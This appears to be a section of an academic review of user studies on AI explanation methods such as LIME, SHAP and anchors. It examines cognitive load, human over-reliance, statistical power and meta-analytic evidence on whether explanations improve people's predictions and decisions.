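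This is good evidence that load varies between explanations, but it can't settle the conflict over LIME and anchors. The classification Herm used puts LIME, SHAP and anchors in the same type because they all show which features led to an answer. The types also differ in the information they give, so one type may both take less effort and lead to better answers because it contains what people need. In that case, the lower effort wouldn't be the cause of the better answers.

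Studies from 2025 suggest that an explanation can reduce the total effort of a task even though it gives people more to read. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people worked with explanations of an algorithm that searches for the best settings for a process. Their ratings of mental demand on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100, fell significantly with all three formats tested, for example from 64.1 to 59.4 with rules. The formats did not differ significantly on any part of the questionnaire. The study compared these ratings with ones the same people gave in a baseline phase, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

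*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, found that mental demand was generally lower with more explanation, and that short, clear and relevant explanations showed the most promise. The paper also cites an earlier study that found no difference in mental load between people who saw explanations and people who saw only the AI's advice.

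*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found a benefit only for counterfactual explanations, which lowered cognitive load and made people rely on the AI more when it was right. Explanations that showed similar examples had no measurable effect, although they looked almost identical to the counterfactual ones on the screen, so visual design alone can't explain the difference in load. The finding comes from an analysis made after the main results were known. It also doesn't establish whether people relied on the AI because the explanation was easy or found the task easy because they had accepted the AI's answer.

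Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, compared six explanations that differed in how much information they included and whether they contrasted the AI's answer with an alternative. None was best overall. What people valued depended on the person and the situation, including how much mental effort the explanation took and how engaged they were. Ahn and Alikhani see this as one reason earlier studies disagree. On that view, a study that finds one method clearly works best may have found the one that suited its participants.

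### When an explanation isn't worth reading

So far, load has meant the effort of using an explanation, but people can also decide that the effort isn't worthwhile. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) argues that people weigh what they gain and lose by checking the AI against what they gain and lose by simply accepting its answer. On this account, over-reliance is often a choice, and people will check more if checking takes less effort or mistakes have worse consequences.

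Five experiments tested this with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. How often people accepted the AI's wrong answers depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation, and the money they could earn. Explanations reduced over-reliance in some conditions, particularly when they made the AI's answer to a hard maze much easier to check.

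The payments in Zhang and colleagues' experiment show how little an income chart may be worth to a reader. A correct answer was worth seven cents more than a wrong one, and the AI was wrong on a quarter of the records. Suppose that studying a chart would let someone catch an extra tenth of the AI's mistakes, without rejecting any more of its correct answers. The expected gain per record is

0.25 × 0.10 × 7 cents = 0.175 cents

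For someone who values their time at $10 an hour, that amount pays for about 0.6 seconds of reading. Many participants care about getting answers right, but the money gave them almost no reason to add up eight bars.

Reading the explanation is more worthwhile in a prediction test, because participants who skip it have little else to go on. This may partly explain why Hase and Bansal's students benefited from LIME charts while people making decisions gained nothing measurable from SHAP charts, even if both kinds of chart took the same effort to read.

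Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found by accident how little attention people give to AI explanations. They asked online participants to predict whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. Three groups also saw which facts about the student had influenced the AI's suggestion, shown as highlights in the data table, as a bar chart or as text. A fourth group saw no explanation. The analysis covers 283 people.

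To catch careless participants, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations that told readers to choose the wrong answer. Of those shown the instruction, 87% missed it. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. These people were about as accurate as participants in a supervised pilot study, so they were not just clicking through.

The hidden instruction makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because it appeared with the easiest student in the set, and everyone's first answer already matched the AI's. Participants generally spent only about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with them, which is sensible if they wanted the explanation mainly to settle a disagreement. But this made them unlikely to notice a strange reason behind an answer they shared with the AI.

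The highlights, bar charts and text all contained the same kind of information about the features. Compared with no explanation, participants spent 1.9 times as long on the AI's suggestion with highlights, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart, and 4.0 times as long with text. When the AI disagreed with them, the bar charts and text also made them much more likely to switch to its answer. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read the text spent the most time but could barely tell good advice from bad, switching 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong.

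Longer reading times weren't associated with better decisions overall either. Final answers were right 75.1% of the time when people read for less than two seconds and 66.8% when they read for more than twenty. Hard cases probably took longer, so this doesn't mean that reading made decisions worse. Spillner and colleagues didn't plan any of these analyses in advance, and they present them as exploratory.

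Explanations can also improve performance without slowing people down, as heatmaps did for the factory workers and radiologists studied by Senoner and colleagues. The radiologists improved by accepting more of the AI's correct answers (82.1%, compared with 72.4% without heatmaps), but they also overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8%, compared with 57.7%). A quick look at the marked area seems to have made the AI's advice more convincing, whether or not it was right.

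Designers can try to make people think about a case for themselves. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three cognitive forcing designs, which interrupt people before they can accept the AI's advice. One had people commit to their own answer first, one made them wait for the advice, and one showed it only if they asked. According to Spillner and colleagues, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simply showing an explanation did, but people liked them less. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.

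Two of the census experiments already included a forcing step. Zhang and colleagues made participants commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, and in the main accuracy test by Weerts and colleagues, students judged each record without a chart before they judged it with one. SHAP charts did not measurably improve accuracy in either experiment, so the lack of a forcing step can't explain these two results.

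Having to answer first, though, makes people think about the record without making them study the chart. *Incremental XAI* (2024) makes the related point that prompting people to think about an explanation doesn't make it any less demanding. Answering first may also make people stubborn. In Spillner and colleagues' study, participants who had spent longer on their own answer were less likely to give it up, and the researchers ask whether answering first might lead people to reject good advice as well as bad.

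### Are load and training separate causes?

Dorsch and Moll list technical training and cognitive load as two reasons for the conflict. Cognitive load theory closely connects them. A person who has learned a subject stores its patterns in long-term memory and can treat each pattern as one item, as with the three agencies. A student who has often seen SHAP charts may take in "married, strongly positive, the rest cancels out" at a glance, while a beginner sees eight separate bars. If training helps in this way, it works by reducing load, and listing the two as separate reasons would count the same cause twice.

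Mental effort and training can also vary independently. Sixteen anchors are hard to remember whatever someone has studied, and training can change what people do with an explanation without making it easier to read. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, people with experience of AI spent about as long on the AI's suggestions as people without it, but the text explanations did less to make them switch. Their experience seems to have made them more sceptical, which is separate from mental effort. Training may also be linked to other traits that affect the results. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, lists need for cognition and skill at reading charts among the characteristics that can change an explanation's effect. Both are probably more common among computer science students than among the general public.

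To separate the effects of training and mental load, researchers would have to vary them independently. If training works by reducing load, trained people should lose their advantage when they have to remember a string of digits while reading the chart, and beginners should catch up when the chart already shows the totals. None of the four census teams ran either test.

The theory also predicts the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners is useless or even harmful to people who already know the subject. A beginner in algebra learns well from a solution with every step written out. An advanced student already has a method, and has to use working memory to read the steps, compare them with that method and discard what is redundant. The advanced student may do better with the problem alone.

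A full reversal for AI explanations would mean that the same explanation improved beginners' performance and worsened experts', and a measure of effort would have to show that load was responsible. No explanation study seems to have tested all of this together. Gaube and colleagues found that marked X-rays helped non-specialist physicians and that the effects were different for radiologists. This resembles part of the pattern, but a difference between the groups isn't enough to show that load caused it. Tambwekar and Gombolay found that the advantage of trees and programs over plain text depended on people's computing experience. However, they compared formats with one another, and testing for a reversal requires comparing an explanation with no explanation.

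The experiment by Weerts and colleagues had some of the conditions in which a reversal might appear. The participants were students who knew some machine learning and could already see the model's confidence, so much of the information in the SHAP chart was redundant for them. If redundant guidance burdened them, they should have reported more effort and made worse decisions with the chart, but equivalence tests found no meaningful difference in effort or decision quality.

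## How much of the conflict could be chance, and what do pooled results show?

Researchers have suggested that differences in training, task and mental effort explain why explanation methods did well in one experiment and badly in another. But small experiments produce different results even when the methods and the people are the same, so some of the conflict may be due to chance.

### Did LIME beat anchors in 2020?

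Hase and Bansal spread 39 tests over ten conditions, so each method's result on the census data comes from about four students. They report a margin of error with each gain. The gain plus or minus this margin is a 95% confidence interval. If the experiment were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gain. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if explanations made no difference.

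| Method | Gain on the census data | 95% range | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 11.25 points | 2.4 to 20.1 | .014 |
| Decision boundary | 5.27 | −4.8 to 15.4 | .271 |
| Anchors | 5.01 | −3.6 to 13.6 | .234 |
| Prototypes | 1.68 | −8.4 to 11.8 | .711 |
| Composite | 0.33 | −10.0 to 10.6 | .952 |

LIME's gain is statistically significant at the usual 5% level and the gain for anchors is not, because only LIME's range excludes zero. This doesn't show that LIME is the better method, since each test compares a method's gain with zero, not with the other method's gain. If two methods had gains of 9 and 8 points, each with a margin of error of 8.5 points, only the first gain would be significant, although the two differ by a single point.

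Comparing the methods requires a margin for the difference between them. If the two estimates are independent, it is

margin of the difference = √(8.83² + 8.58²) ≈ 12.3 points

LIME's lead is 6.2 points, with a 95% range from anchors being 6 points better to LIME being about 19 points better. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about a third of such experiments. The study therefore doesn't show that LIME beats anchors.

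The two estimates may not be fully independent. No student contributed to both, because those who returned for a second test switched to the other dataset, but everyone who worked on the census data saw the same records. If some of those records were easy with any explanation, both gains would be too high, and the true margin of error for the difference would be smaller than 12.3 points. The 6.2-point lead would be significant only if the errors in the two estimates had a correlation above about 0.74. The published tables don't give this correlation, but anyone can calculate it from the data Hase and Bansal released.

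The small number of students has the opposite effect. Hase and Bansal calculated their margins of error with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the students and records already in the study. Four students are too few to show how much students vary, so margins calculated this way tend to be too narrow.

The five methods' census gains are also compatible with a single true gain of about 5 points. Cochran's Q, a standard test of whether several results differ by more than chance, gives p ≈ .54, again treating the gains as independent. Some of the 5 points could come from practice, since every student went through the material twice and no group repeated the test without explanations.

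### One success in ten comparisons

The table above is half of a larger one, which also has five results for film reviews. With ten tests, at least one result is more likely to be significant by chance than with five. If all ten true effects were zero and the tests were independent, there would be about a 13% chance of at least one p-value of .014 or lower.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives .005 here. LIME's p-value is above that threshold. The gain for prototypes in the counterfactual test, which comes from a second table of ten comparisons, has a p-value of .032, so it is significant at 5% but not after the correction.

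Weerts and colleagues did apply the correction, using a threshold of .005 for every test they reported. LIME's gain would not have been significant at that threshold. So the apparent contrast between "LIME helped" and "SHAP didn't" comes partly from the two teams using different thresholds, although the SHAP result would not have been significant under either one.

The Bonferroni correction is strict, so it makes real effects easier to miss. A reader interested only in whether LIME helps with census data needs to consider only one of the ten comparisons. Evidence from outside the experiment also supports LIME. Students in 2018 became more precise as they saw more LIME charts, and the software agents trained by Chen and colleagues predicted the census model better with LIME. It is reasonable to believe that LIME helps people predict this model, but the gain is probably smaller than 11 points.

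There is reason to expect a smaller gain because, with a margin of error of 8.83 points, an observed gain had to be at least about 9 points to be statistically significant. If LIME's true gain were 5 points, the experiment would have detected it about one time in five, and every significant result would have overstated it by at least three quarters.

### How much data would it take?

An experiment's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Hase and Bansal's experiment had a power of about 17% for a true difference of 6.2 points between LIME and anchors. The standard error of that difference, which is its margin divided by 1.96, is about 6.3 points. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true difference has to be 2.80 standard errors, so

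data needed ÷ data collected = (2.80 × 6.28 ÷ 6.24)² ≈ 8

Students gave 179 responses with LIME and 215 with anchors. Eight times as many would be about 1,400 and 1,700 responses, which would require roughly 30 students per method, about as many as Hase and Bansal recruited for the whole study.

The calculation assumes that the true difference equals the observed one. If the true difference were half as large, the experiment would need about 32 times the original data. The calculation also assumes that the two estimates are independent and that new students and records would vary as much as the old ones. Researchers would have to add records as well as students, because testing a hundred students on the same few records would not show whether those records were typical.

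### Do the 2018 and 2020 results really disagree?

The precision and coverage figures published in 2018 are consistent with groups of 13 students making ten predictions each. On that basis, students answered 56 of the 130 items after seeing one anchor, and got all of them right. After seeing one LIME chart, they answered 116 and got about 79 right.

Chance could not plausibly produce anchors' lead in precision if every answer were independent. But answers from the same student tend to be right or wrong together. At the other extreme, if each student counted as only one answer, the comparison would be 13 out of 13 against about 9 out of 13, which gives a p-value of about .10. The actual dependence between answers is somewhere between these extremes, so the lead is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

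Hase and Bansal didn't measure precision, because their students had to answer every question. If each "I don't know" in the 2018 study is counted as a coin flip, anchors' lead shrinks to about 5 points after one explanation. With 130 predictions per method, that lead has a margin of error of about 11 points, even if every prediction is independent.

When both experiments are scored on every item, their results look much less contradictory. Anchors lead by 5 points in the 2018 experiment and LIME leads by 6 in the 2020 one, a difference of about 11 points with a margin of error of about 17. LIME was also ahead in the 2018 experiment after two explanations. The comparison is rough, because one set of results consists of final scores and the other of gains, and half of the 2020 testing was counterfactual. Still, the published numbers can be explained without a difference in training, display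 or mental effort.

Chance is a less convincing explanation for the contrast between LIME in 2020 and SHAP in 2019. LIME improved people's predictions of the model by about 10 points more than SHAP improved people's judgments of incomes, with a margin of error of about 9 points. The gap is just large enough to be statistically significant, but it is exaggerated because LIME's result was the best of ten.

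### When "no significant effect" means something

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Weerts and colleagues found that SHAP charts significantly improved decisions on the census data, but their results support quite different conclusions.

Zhang and colleagues had only nine people in each group, so their high p-values for accuracy (.457) and for the effect of charts on switching to the AI's answer (.66) don't rule out a benefit. A comparison of two groups that small has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 1.4 standard deviations. That is about 10 percentage points if participants' scores differed only through luck on their 40 records, and more if participants also differed in skill.

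A chart that raised accuracy by 5 points would be worth having, and this experiment would usually have missed it.

Weerts and colleagues can go further because their equivalence test ruled out both a harm and a benefit of 5 points or more, each with a p-value below .001. The published test statistics imply a gain of about 1.2 points, with a 95% range from −1.1 to 3.5. (The published averages of 59% and 61% are rounded.)

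This calculation treats the 978 answers as independent, but they came from 102 students who each gave about ten, and allowing for that would widen the range. The standard error could grow by about a quarter before the result failed the researchers' strict threshold, and almost double before it failed the usual one. Their conclusion is therefore fairly robust for these ten records, but ten is a small number to generalise from. The researchers describe the equivalence test as post hoc, meaning they added it after the main test, so readers have to judge for themselves whether 5 points is the right limit.

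Their second experiment, on school results, gives a sense of how little an ordinary null result can exclude. Its estimate for SHAP is compatible with multiplying a person's odds of being right by anything from about 0.5 to 2.6. For someone who is right 60% of the time without a chart, that means an accuracy between roughly 42% and 80% with one. (The estimate applies to a chart that neither matches nor contradicts people's intuitions.)

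None of Hase and Bansal's methods could have passed the equivalence test either, because their margins of error on the census data are all above 8 points. Even an observed gain of zero would have left a true gain of 5 points possible. Their study is therefore not evidence that anchors don't help people predict the model.

### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

A direct replication repeats an experiment on new participants with the same method, task and measure. Nobody appears to have published one for any of the four census experiments. Hase and Bansal came closest by reusing the 2018 code and data preparation, but they deliberately changed the test. Two teams that used other tasks repeated their own experiments and got the same main results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used apartment prices, and Buçinca and colleagues used food photographs. Findings in this field can therefore be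 stable when the experiment stays the same.

In a fifth census experiment, reported in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and colleagues (2020) compared people who had no AI, people who saw an AI's predictions, and people who saw predictions with anchor explanations. The two tasks were judging incomes from the census data and judging whether defendants would reoffend. Seeing the predictions tended to improve decisions, but adding anchors did not improve them further.

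Dorsch and Moll expected if-then rules to suit decision-makers better than charts. But on the census data, neither rules nor SHAP charts have measurably improved decisions about real incomes. The difficulty of adding up bars can't explain the result for rules, which have no bars.

Replications are scarce partly because user studies are scarce. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) states its main finding in its title. It also cites a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five tested explanations on users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. The under-1% and one-in-five figures differ because the first covers the whole field and the second covers only its top conferences.

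The number of studies has grown quickly. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) counted 220 papers with user studies published between 2012 and July 2022. Six were from 2018, 46 from 2020 and 84 from 2021. When that many teams run small experiments, some will get opposite results by chance. If a hundred teams tested a method that did nothing, about five would find a significant effect, with some finding benefit and others harm.

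Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed a larger set of 607 papers with user studies. They presented the review at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. One of the researchers, Erik Štrumbelj, had co-written the 2014 experiment in which SHAP-style explanations helped people predict a model. They found that most user studies had shortcomings of several kinds:

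- **Baselines.** Most studies made no comparison with a baseline, so a reader can't tell what people would have achieved without the explanation.
- **Placebos.** Most had no placebo explanation, so a benefit might come from seeing any extra text or color on the screen.
- **Reproducibility.** Most were not reproducible, and most didn't discuss their limitations.
- **Realism.** Most bore little resemblance to real users and real settings.

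By these standards, the census experiments are better than average. Each compared people who saw explanations with people who didn't, or with the same people before they saw any, and Hase and Bansal released their code, data and models. But none of the original four used a placebo or tested people doing their own jobs. The lack of a placebo could matter a good deal, because in Guo and colleagues' analysis of hotel reviews, highlighting random words produced most of the gain that LIME did. Nobody knows how much of LIME's 11-point gain on the census data a chart of random bars would have produced.

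Another reason for caution is that researchers often test methods they developed themselves. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps from 52 publications. In 52% of the publications, the user study was added to a paper presenting a technical innovation. The student experiment in the 2018 paper that introduced anchors was a similar addition. Researchers who have just developed a method know its strengths and may, without dishonesty, design a test that suits it.

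### What happens when the results are pooled?

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Because experiments use different scores, it first converts each result to a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a value of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

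*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) included nine of the 393 articles it started from. Each had to report how accurately people made decisions in a classification task, both with and without AI help, and had to use different people in each condition. The nine articles contained 44 studies, counting each version of the AI's help separately.

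People did almost no better with an AI's predictions and explanations than with its predictions alone. The pooled difference was 0.07 in favor of explanations (95% range −0.15 to 0.30), based on 11 studies and 999 observations. People given both predictions and explanations did clearly better than people with no AI, by 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79), but that benefit came from the predictions.

If the true average effect is 0.07, detecting it with 80% power would take about 3,200 people in each of two groups. Zhang and colleagues had nine in each. At the usual sample sizes, estimates will be mostly noise, some positive and some negative, and the few that reach significance will be much larger than the true average.

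Chance can't account for all the variation, however. I² estimates the share of the variation between pooled results that reflects real differences rather than chance, and it was 57% in the comparison of AI with and without explanations. Schemmer and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new study would probably fall, of −0.59 to 0.74. With a standard deviation of 10 points, that ranges from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 7. Explanations seem to help in some settings and harm in others, which the near-zero average obscures.

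The analysis provides little evidence about the original conflict because it includes only one of the four experiments, the one by Zhang and colleagues. It excludes the experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues and by Hase and Bansal because they tested whether people could predict the model's output, and the first experiment by Weerts and colleagues because it gave the same students both conditions. It does include Alufaisan and colleagues' tests of anchors, one of which showed the largest harm from explanations in the comparison. Schemmer and colleagues also counted confidence scores as explanations, so their pooled figure covers more than methods like SHAP and anchors.

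Four years later, with three times as many articles available, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27, again restricted to classification tasks. In the comparison between AI with explanations and AI alone, which covered 7,706 participants, explanations brought only a small additional gain.

Haag tested two possible reasons why studies disagree. The first was risk of bias, a rating of how likely a study's design and reporting are to distort its result. Studies with a higher risk reported larger gains from explanations. This suggests that some of the favorable results come from weak methods, and that the small average gain may be an overestimate.

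The second was the type of explanation. Haag compared feature attributions such as LIME and SHAP, explanations that show similar examples, and counterfactual explanations, in which he included anchors. The type alone made no significant difference to people's performance, so the pooled evidence on decisions doesn't support ranking either charts or rules higher in general.

The largest analysis is also the least specific to explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for papers, select them and extract the results, which yielded 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Each paper had to be peer-reviewed, in English, and compare people working alone with people working with a generative AI system, such as a chatbot. This excludes experiments that used simple predictive models, like the ones on the census data.

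People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the combination underperformed the better of the two alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). A 2024 meta-analysis by the same researchers found the same pattern, with a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a loss of 0.23 against the better of the two. It covered 370 effect sizes and mostly older kinds of AI. I² in the new analysis was about 93%, so its averages are a poor guide to any particular task.

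Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it gave an explanation (p = .002). Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations had a near-zero effect, but the two analyses made different comparisons. Schemmer and colleagues compared an explained AI with an unexplained one. Vaccaro and colleagues compared people using AI with people working alone, then checked whether the gains were larger in experiments with explanations. Those experiments may also have had better AI systems or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they call the results exploratory.

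| Meta-analysis | What it covers | Explained AI compared with AI alone | People with AI compared with people alone | Possible causes of variation it tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 articles, accuracy in classification | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.59 with explanations | Type of data |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 articles, performance in classification | Small gain | Better with explanations | Risk of bias, type of explanation |
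| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 420 papers on generative AI | Not pooled | 0.53 | Abilities of people and AI, task, division of labor, explanations, crowd workers and others |

Rong and colleagues' survey covers 97 core papers, including more of the relevant studies than the first two analyses, and it includes experiments on understanding and trust as well as decisions. But it doesn't combine the results into an average effect, so it can't show how much the choice of measure changes the result.

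### Why can't pooled results identify the cause?

None of these analyses tests the three reasons Dorsch and Moll proposed for the conflicting results. They don't compare participants with and without a machine-learning background, or test whether explanations that take more mental effort do worse. They also don't compare how explanations affect people's ability to predict a model's behavior with how they affect people's decisions. The two analyses that focus on explanations couldn't do this because they include only decision tasks.

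Vaccaro and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of participants' background. They found that crowd workers benefited less from AI than other participants (p < .001). But crowd workers also differ from other participants in pay, motivation and the tasks they are given, not only in what they have studied, and the other participants might include surgeons, schoolchildren and machine learning students. The finding is therefore weak evidence on whether a statistics course helps someone read a LIME chart.

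Adding more studies doesn't automatically solve this. A simple model of the census experiments would be

result = average effect + effect of training + effect of the task + effect of the method + chance

In the original four studies, both teams that asked people to predict the model's output used LIME and anchors, and both teams that asked about real incomes used SHAP, so the effect of the task can't be separated from the effect of the method. If the gap between LIME and SHAP is 10 points, the task could account for all, some or none of it, with the method accounting for the rest. Every such split fits the data equally well, and more experiments with the same pairing of task and method wouldn't change that.

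Alufaisan and colleagues departed from this pattern by using anchors for a decision task. Three teams have now tested anchors on the census data, covering both questions between them, but with different participants and procedures. None of the five teams had people judge incomes with LIME charts or predict the model's output with SHAP charts.

Even a clear pattern across studies may not hold for individuals. Suppose experiments with technically trained participants reported larger gains. The training might have caused those gains, or researchers might have given trained participants more informative charts and longer instructions. In that case, trained people might gain no more than others in the same experiment.

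A lack of difference between groups of studies is just as hard to interpret. Haag draws on cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform best when information comes in a form that suits their task. If so, feature charts might help in one task and rules in another. Averaging the results for each type of explanation over all tasks could then show no difference between the types, even if choosing the right one for a given task mattered a great deal.
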